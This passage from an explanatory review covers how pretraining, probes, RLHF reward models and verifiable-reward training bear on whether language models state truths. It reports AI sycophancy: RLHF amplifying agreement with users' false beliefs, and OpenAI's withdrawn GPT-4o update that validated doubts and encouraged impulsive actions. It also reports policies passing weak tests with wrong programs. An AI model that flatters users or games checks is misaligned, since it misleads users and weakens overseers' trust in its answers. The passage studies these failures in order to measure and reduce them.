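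Ravfogel and colleagues present the small model as a proof of concept and say that other mechanisms could produce the same separation. Their evidence that false statements cluster in real text is weak. In 2,913 news articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks events that the article says did not happen, so it can apply to the event in a true sentence, such as "the minister did not resign".

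In this work, "truth" also has a special meaning. It is the attribute that appears most often with a subject in training. If the training corpus usually named Berlin as the capital of France, a model of this kind would treat "Paris" as false and become less confident in predicting the text that follows.

### Random errors and coherent errors

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether correct answers have an advantage even when they are no more frequent than wrong ones. The main corpus contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. In one version, a generator picked each error at random from those possible for the problem. In another, all errors for a given type of problem followed one coherent false rule.

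Researchers usually measure such a preference by pair accuracy, which is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one particular wrong solution. This is misleading when an error can take many forms. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem a probability of 0.5 and each of ten wrong answers 0.05, because it only matches the frequencies in its training text and doesn't remember which error appeared. The correct answer is ten times as probable as any single wrong answer, so pair accuracy is 100%, even though the wrong answers together are as probable as the correct one.

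Krestnikov's alternative counts all the wrong answers that the generator could have produced, $w_1$ to $w_n$, and calculates the share of the total probability that goes to the correct answer, c:

$$S=\frac{P(c)}{P(c)+P(w_1)+\dots+P(w_n)}$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50%, however many wrong answers there are. The two measures gave very different results:

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Summed share, random errors | Summed share, coherent rule |
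|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models favoured correct answers over random errors, and by much less than its pair accuracy suggests. Small models also assign probability to answers that never appeared in their training data, so the smaller models' low shares for correct answers do not mean that they favoured errors. On a related corpus with no errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answer a share of 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for one with 86 million.

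No model in the table favoured correct answers over the coherent false rule. The shares are slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. With solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov also replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs, and the models preferred the original paragraph slightly less than half the time. When 60% of the solutions to the mathematical problems followed a coherent false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs.

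Cross-entropy does not reward the nine-point advantage over random errors. Each problem appears once with each kind of solution, so the loss is lowest at a share of exactly 50%. The advantage must come from how the network learns, perhaps because one correct method is easier to learn than thousands of unrelated mistakes.

Krestnikov originally proposed a more precise version of that explanation, based on compression. Lowering cross-entropy is equivalent to finding a shorter code for the text. A correct method has to be stored only once to work for every problem, while random errors have to be stored one by one. A coherent false rule is as compact as the correct method, so it should do equally well. Two experiments meant to confirm this failed to.

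The first experiment increased the number of false rules in the corpus, with each problem's rule picked at random. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, which had looked like strong support, but the summed share barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second experiment used a single false rule that multiplied two numbers and then added an offset from a stored table. A longer table takes more space to describe, so the compression account predicts a stronger preference for the correct answer. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the correct answer's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% in the largest model, but its share against all the possible errors fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Models that had not learned the table were spreading their probability over its entries, which left less on the one error in the corpus and so raised the correct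 answer's share against it.

Krestnikov withdrew the claim that preference depends on description length and now treats compression as a motivation for the work. The second experiment also produced an unexplained exception to the main result. When the table had one entry, the false rule was as coherent as any other, but the correct answer still had a share of 55.6%.

Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave similar results on problems not seen in training. The correct answer's share was 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against a coherent rule. It fell to 43.1–44.7% when the last digit of a number in the problem determined which error the corpus contained, a pattern that the models could learn. So predictability seems to matter more than description length. In the last case, the models may only have become less confident in the correct answer, which still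 beat the specific error in the corpus, rather than come to favour the false system. All these models are small by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones.

For ordinary facts, this suggests that independent misprints in many records would do less damage than one misprint that everybody copied.

### Finding truth directions with linear probes

These experiments measured what models predict. To find out whether a model represents truth internally, researchers usually train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a version that needs almost no training. They run the model on labelled true and false statements, record the activations at the end of each statement, and subtract the average for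 the false statements from the average for the true ones:

$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad p(x)=\sigma(\theta^{\top}x)$$

The vector θ is the candidate "truth direction". For a new statement with activations x, measured from the overall average, the probe calculates how far x lies along θ, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

In the larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on statements such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also changed the models' activations. Adding the probe's direction, θ, while a model processed a false statement made it more likely to label the statement true, and subtracting θ while it processed a true statement made it more likely to label the statement false. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that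 the model treats the altered false statement as it would a true one, or the reverse. Their best probe for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probe was only detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Across negated statements like this one, truth and probability were strongly negatively correlated. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on these statements, so the truth probes must have been detecting something besides plausibility. But adding the "likely text" direction to the activations was surprisingly effective at changing the model's true-or-false answers, and they could not explain why.

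Consensus is harder than probability to rule out as the property a probe detects. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used simple, uncontroversial statements, so the true statements were also the commonly believed ones. A probe for either property would pass all their tests, as they acknowledge.

Methods that find a direction without labels may also find one that represents something other than the model's knowledge. The best known, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, on the theory that few features other than knowledge would behave that way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the question can satisfy this condition perfectly. They also showed the problem in practice. When they added a line to film reviews saying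 whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive, the method found Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Keeping track of what characters think helps a model predict text, and the condition doesn't separate their opinions from the model's own knowledge.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) object in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that probes depend on typical wording. They rewrote statements with typos, in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or in French and Spanish, and trained new probes on the altered versions. The less the wording resembled ordinary training text, the worse the probes separated true statements from false ones, even for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. This is evidence against a stable truth direction, but it is weaker than it looks. The model may have been unable to understand some of the garbled sentences,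 as a person might be, and in that case it could not represent whether they were true.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, then asked them about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than a year there. Across snapshots from different points in pretraining, the open model OLMo 3 switched back and forth between judging what was true and what merely sounded true, while its loss appeared stable. Larger models switched less on easier tasks. So a model can have the information needed to tell truth from plausibility and still not use it consistently.

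Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned. Some hallucinations produce internal states that largely overlap with those behind factual answers, and standard detectors miss them. This fits the fact that the model's information comes from its training text. A model recalls a memorised misprint the same way it recalls a correct date, and no probe could find the correct date inside it.

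Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They argue that models have many truth directions, some specific to one kind of statement and some general. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional, worked well on the others but did little better than chance when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them, so a general direction exists, even though narrower training doesn't find it.

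Probes can be useful before anyone has established what they measure. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports an experiment in which models wrote biographies, discarded doubtful claims, and then trained on what remained. For a Mistral model, discarding claims that a probe classed as false led to new biographies in which Wikipedia supported 76.6% of the claims. The figure was 69.5% when the researchers instead checked the training claims against reference documents.

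### Using truth to predict falsehoods

Learning to predict text may lead a model to represent truth without leading it to state the truth. In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial corpus, the model learned to give the correct attribute in the second statement less probability when it detected that the first was false. This lowered its loss on false examples, because a false first statement was a sign that the second would be false too.

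Joshi and colleagues found something similar in their arithmetic models. Just before the answer, the model's internal state contained both the true and the false result, whichever kind of agent was writing. The model seemed to compute both and then output the one that fit the agent.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found a comparable result with role-play in a much larger model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, they trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer as figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether". The training raised the probe's score for false beliefs of the figure's era by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The model had learned to speak as the character with little change in what the probe detected, although they caution that the probe may track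 coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Ying and colleagues found that pushing a model along its most general truth direction made its answers slightly worse, whereas pushing it along more specific directions improved them. The general direction may therefore have little to do with what the model asserts.

If a model already holds both the true and the false answer to a question, later training may only need to change which one it gives. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of its answers that another model judged truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Part of that gain may come from wording, since the right answer on this benchmark is often a denial. On a separate set of misconceptions, the rate rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers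 instead reduced the rate on TruthfulQA to 10%.

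## Rewards learned from human and AI preferences

Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers required someone to supply those answers. RLHF only requires people to say which of two responses they prefer. Developers can therefore use it for requests that have no reference answer, but it trains models to be truthful only to the extent that people prefer truthful responses.

### From comparisons to a reward

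From many choices between two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt x, developers have to work out a number for each response. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a score r, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

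If two responses have equal scores, raters pick each half the time. With a lead of 0.5, the higher-scoring response wins 62% of the time, and with a lead of 2 it wins 88%. Developers train the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Like the pretraining loss, the reward model's loss measures how well a model predicts what people did, and it has no term for whether either response is true. With enough data, and if the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry assumption, the difference in reward between two responses converges to the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second.

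Raters might compare two replies about when the surveyor Edith Marlow was born. One hesitantly gives the right date, 14 March 1931, and the other confidently gives 2 June. If 40% of the raters look up her obituary and choose the right date, while the other 60% don't check and choose the confident reply, the right date wins 40% of the comparisons. Its reward is then about 0.41 lower than the wrong date's (ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41), even though every rater who checked chose it. If both replies had sounded equally sure and the raters who didn't check had split evenly, the right date would have won 70% of the comparisons and its reward would have been about 0.85 higher.

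In both versions the reward depends on the truth, because the raters who checked would have preferred the other answer if she had been born on 2 June. Such a reward can still rank a false answer above a true one.

Facts can also influence the reward through the reward model's pretraining, since developers usually build reward models from language models. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) shows how one such model, based on Qwen3-32B, scored answers about the capital of Italy. "Rome" alone scored highest. Adding, truthfully, that people call it the Eternal City lowered the score at first, but the score partly recovered by the end of the phrase. Calling Rome the City of Love lowered the score. A reward model pretrained on enough text about Rome could score the answers this way even if no rater had compared them.

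This second channel matters because the reward model scores most of what the policy writes during training without any rater seeing it. If no rater checked a person's birthday and the corpus never mentioned it, the true date cannot affect the reward.

### How training reweights responses

If developers trained the policy only to maximise the reward, it could drift toward strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for a prompt x as

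$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where KL is the same divergence as in the pretraining loss. A larger β makes the penalty weaker and so puts more pressure on the policy to score well. (Many other papers multiply the penalty by β instead, which makes their β the inverse of this one.)

The best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\right]$$

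To see why, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$$

The policy cannot change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. In practice, training only approximates this because the network has limited capacity and developers stop before it converges.

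### When agreement with a false belief increases

Shapira and colleagues used this formula to study sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's false belief. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of A under a policy is then the share of its responses that agree. After training, that share is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[A]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[A\,e^{\beta r}\right]}{Z}$$

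Subtracting the original share, and remembering that Z is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ under the base model, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[A\,e^{\beta r}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(A,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

Z is always positive, so agreement with the false belief rises exactly when its covariance with the exponentiated reward is positive. The same holds for any other property of a response, including truth.

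For numbers, let p be the share of the base model's responses that agree, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among the agreeing and correcting responses. The share after training is

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

If every agreeing response scores 0.5 more than every correction, then $m_1/m_0=e^{0.5\beta}$. In the last row of the table, every correction instead scores 0.5 more than every agreeing response.

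| Reward favours | Agreement before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 50% | 62% | 88% |
| Agreement | 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| Correction | 50% | 38% | 12% |

A gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters choosing agreement over correction 62% of the time. At β = 4 the policy therefore agrees much more often than the raters' preference would suggest. A model that almost always corrects the mistake hardly changes at β = 1, because its small probability of agreeing is still small after being multiplied.

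The gap in average reward determines whether agreement becomes more or less common only when β is small. Suppose that every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10%, perhaps the unusually clear ones, score 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3, and at β = 0.5 its share of responses rises from 50% to 55%. At β = 2 its share falls to 15%, because the few high-scoring corrections become much more common. Similarly, a few very highly rated flattering responses could make agreement more common even if corrections had the higher average reward.

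The share of comparisons that agreement wins can also mislead, because differences in reward follow the log-odds of winning. If 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% beat them only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons but has a lower average reward than correction. Raters who firmly reject the worst falsehoods can therefore outweigh many who mildly prefer agreement.

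Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they hold the mistaken belief themselves. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is the most likely to share the prompt's assumptions.

They also looked for the gap in public reward models. They took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and added a user's mistaken guess, or had the user object to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

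Next they drew N responses from a chat model and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As the theory predicts, increasing N made the chosen response more likely to agree with the user's mistake on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more likely to correct it on the others. Across all the prompts, the model agreed with users' mistakes more often with RLHF training than without it, even though the measured rewards favoured correction on most prompts.

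Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example with a constant gap, λ is 0.5 and agreement stays at 50%. This policy is closer to ordinary RLHF than any other policy that does not increase agreement, so it should preserve most of the other benefits of training. Shapira and colleagues proved this but did not train a model with the penalty. They point to earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal.

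The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and endorsement can be hard to tell from tactful neutrality. It also applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. The correction therefore works by adding factual information that was missing from the raters' choices.

### What preference models respond to

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models favor a user's wrong answer even when they can identify the right one. It used only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the five models tested favored it between 24% and 63% of the time.

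The models also penalised hedging. When a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, their accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. Fein and colleagues could reduce this penalty by removing one direction from the model's activations, which they found by subtracting averages, as Marks and Tegmark did for truth. The same method could not reduce sycophantic agreement with mistaken users without side effects such as reducing agreement with users who were right.

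Style affects rewards even when the content stays the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. The model then rewrote each result without the feature, so both versions were rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

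The reward models scored the exaggerated version higher in more than 60% of pairs, and their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4%. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time. For sycophancy, the reward models made choices similar to people's, but three commercial language models used as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

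Some of this probably came from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, raters chose the only response with a list 65.5% of the time and the only response with jargon 54.4% of the time. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices on the rewritten pairs, but at −0.12 with people's. A reward model can apparently turn a slight regularity in its training data into a preference that people do not share. Training on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version lost reduced the disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

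That study used human judgment as its standard, so it measured departures from human taste, which may itself depart from the truth. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, comes closer to measuring truth. Its factuality part has 475 prompts, each with one accurate response and three inaccurate ones. Some of the inaccurate responses came from models told to make subtle errors. A reward model passes if it scores the accurate response highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Leading reward models scored between about 67% and 87%.

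These scores show that reward models often distinguish accurate from inaccurate answers, but a model that rewards a correct answer in one setting can fail to reward it in another. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.6%, yet in Fein and colleagues' experiment it favoured mistaken users' views 31% of the time on questions it had otherwise got right.

The benchmark's labels also depend on language models. Two of them judged each response independently, and Malik and colleagues kept a label only if both agreed, then checked some examples by hand. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a review of 20 factuality items that a statistical method had flagged as suspicious, about half of which were mislabelled. In one, about an early handheld computer, the response labelled accurate contained invented specifications. That error rate applies only to the flagged items,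 but the errors show that two models can agree on a wrong label.

Removing one bias from the reward can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against that same Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty for long responses. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with open answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, RLHF changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy.

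Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere, so developers have to examine what the policy writes after training on the corrected reward.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

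OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, in a shorter statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

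Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results from users. User approval was both a reward in training and part of the release test, so the test was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at winning approval.

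The update changed several things, so it is unclear how much the button data contributed. The complaints were also more about flattery and emotional validation than false factual statements. Still, the case resembles the one Shapira and colleagues conjecture about, because the person pressing the thumbs-up button also wrote the prompt. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

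### AI feedback from written principles

Developers can replace human raters with a language model, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a well-known version, Constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a judge model compares two responses and selects the one that better follows a given principle. Developers train a preference model on these judgments and then use it to train the policy. The mathematics stays the same, except that the log-odds describe the judge model's choices.

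Written principles can make truth an explicit criterion, which simply asking for a preference does not. A judge can also apply them consistently and cheaply. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), human feedback is often described as noisy but with little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias. The paper also notes that basic AI feedback made models less harmful but sometimes less correct, which led other researchers to combine it with human feedback.

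One reason may be that a demand for truth competes with other demands. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats the principles as voters that may disagree about which of two responses is better. If one response is more accurate but less kind, its reward depends on how the developers combine the votes.

The judge may also fail to apply a principle it has been given. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models to rank responses according to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a weighted sum of scores for 89 specific behaviours to each model's rankings. They scored sycophancy by checking whether a model's answer changed when they removed the user's opinion from the prompt. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, so its rankings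 favoured sycophancy despite the constitution. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Because the researchers could see the weight, they could replace it with a penalty. After training with the penalty, models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user liked it.

Even a judge that tries to put truth first can only apply its own beliefs about what is true. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) includes a judging principle that makes factual accuracy "the gatekeeper" and requires the judge to reject any response with an invented detail, however well written. The judge must also treat implausible or unsupported details as inventions and, on technical topics, "check plausibility". A judge with no source to consult has little besides plausibility to rely on, so it would tend to mark down a true but surprising statement and pass a false one that sounds ordinary.

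*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that designers who choose a constitution's principles are extending their own preferences to the model. A principle about accuracy conveys that the designers want true answers, but the judge must still get a fact such as Edith Marlow's birthday from its own training or from a document.

AI judges do best on questions they could have answered themselves. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tests a method in which the judge answers the question first and uses its answer as a reference. The judge became much better at identifying wrong answers when its own was right, but when it was confidently wrong, it marked down correct answers for disagreeing with it. Research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) indicates that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Averaging the scores of several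 judges does not remove errors they share, and models trained on similar text are likely to share some.

### When a preference for correct answers is enough

People care whether answers are correct. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), 51 people compared two constitutions for an AI system. Factuality was the most common reason for their choices, and 37% mentioned it when explaining their personal preference. Many of the measurements above also support preference training. Good reward models usually picked the accurate response in RewardBench 2, and on most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, correcting the user earned the higher reward.

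However, raters who want accurate responses may find them hard to recognise. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) cites evidence that raters often choose fluent or confident responses even when those responses are wrong. Training may also teach a policy to make errors that are harder for raters to notice.

By the covariance result, training makes true answers more common exactly when truth covaries positively with the exponentiated reward. This condition is easy to meet for a question like what the capital of France is, because raters know the answer, it appears many times in the reward model's training data, and a wrong answer would have to be much more appealing in other ways to make up for the error. When a question involves a popular misconception, raters may share the user's error, and the same training would then make it more common. A reward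 model with a high average score can therefore still be unreliable on a particular subject.

The policy must also give the true answer fairly often before preference training. Suppose a model has never been trained on Edith Marlow's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates equal probability, while every rater checks the obituary. If the right date has a reward 0.5 higher than the others, training at β = 1 raises its probability from 0.27% to only 0.45%. To reach 50%, β times the gap would have to be ln 364, or about 5.9. The model would also have to produce the right date by chance during training before training could reward that answer. Preference training is much better suited to choosing between answers a model already gives than to teaching it new facts.

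*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* proposes a way to make training favour true responses more strongly without waiting for raters to improve. Each response is labelled as factual or not, and the labels are used to correct the preference in pairs where raters chose the false response and to give differences in correctness more weight. The training objective then depends more directly on the facts, but the labels are only as accurate as the person or system that assigns them.

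## Rewards from answer keys, unit tests and proof checkers

For some questions, developers can reward correct answers directly instead of using preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier gives each response a reward of 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails, however polite or confident it sounds. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular in 2025. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

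### From marks to a training signal

DeepSeek paired these rewards with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes G responses to the same prompt, and the verifier gives them the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. GRPO then works out an advantage for each response by comparing it with its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\epsilon}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of its rewards (a measure of how widely they vary), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

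If four responses in a group of eight pass, each of them gets an advantage of +1 and each of the others gets −1. If only one passes, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

When the model never learned a fact, every answer in a group is usually wrong. A model that picks Edith Marlow's birthday at random from 365 dates will include the right one in only 2.2% of groups of eight answers. An admission of ignorance gets the same 0 as a wrong date. Like preference training, RLVR therefore works mainly on answers that a model can already produce some of the time. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, cite studies in which the original model closed much of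 the gap when it was allowed as many attempts per question as the trained one. They also cite long training runs that reached solutions that sampling from the original model did not produce, so RLVR may sometimes do more than select among answers the model could already give.

### What a passing mark certifies

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a key. A pass means that the two match under the program's rules. If the key is wrong, for example because a birthday was misprinted, nothing later in training will reveal the mistake. Such errors are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately false labels, and found that 16.4% of them were right because the official answers were incomplete or the comparison had failed. In a sample of tasks in which a model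 turns a question into a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

A checker can reject a correct answer even when the answer key is right. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote about 5,000 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as by adding a full stop. Of four widely used checkers, the most lenient accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers and the strictest 53.8%. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures.

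One of the four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the key was 10,000 or more. A response of "10,000" would pass whether the true answer was 10,000 or 10,001, even with a correct key.

For computer code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A pass shows only that the program gives the expected outputs on those inputs. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the second. It will pass tests with the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 7) but fail with (7, 3). In a small case study in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) found that a weak set of checks accepted every incorrect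 program, while a stricter set with hidden tests accepted none.

Gupta and Joshi cite larger audits with similar results. HumanEval is a benchmark of short programming problems. When researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 29%. Another audit sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a repeated search found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. But extra tests can introduce errors. In the same audit, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to catch such repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution.

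Developers can also give a language model the answer key and ask whether a response agrees with it. These judges handle unusual wording better, but they tend to be too lenient, and researchers have gotten some to approve responses that contained no answer.

### How errors weaken the signal

Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate, the share of right responses that it rejects. A right response then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

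$$J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only this difference affects learning, and the training signal scales with J. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero wrong answers earn more reward on average than correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

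| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

The judge gives right responses an average reward of 0.84 and wrong ones 0.34. Training should still move the model toward right answers, with a signal a little over half as strong as the rule-based checker's.

Policies can learn from far worse verifiers than this if the errors are random. In one experiment that the survey describes, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which made both error rates 40% and J only 0.2. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. When they reversed 50%, J was zero and the model did not learn. Random errors push the policy in no consistent direction, so over many prompts it can learn from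 even a slight tendency to reward right answers.

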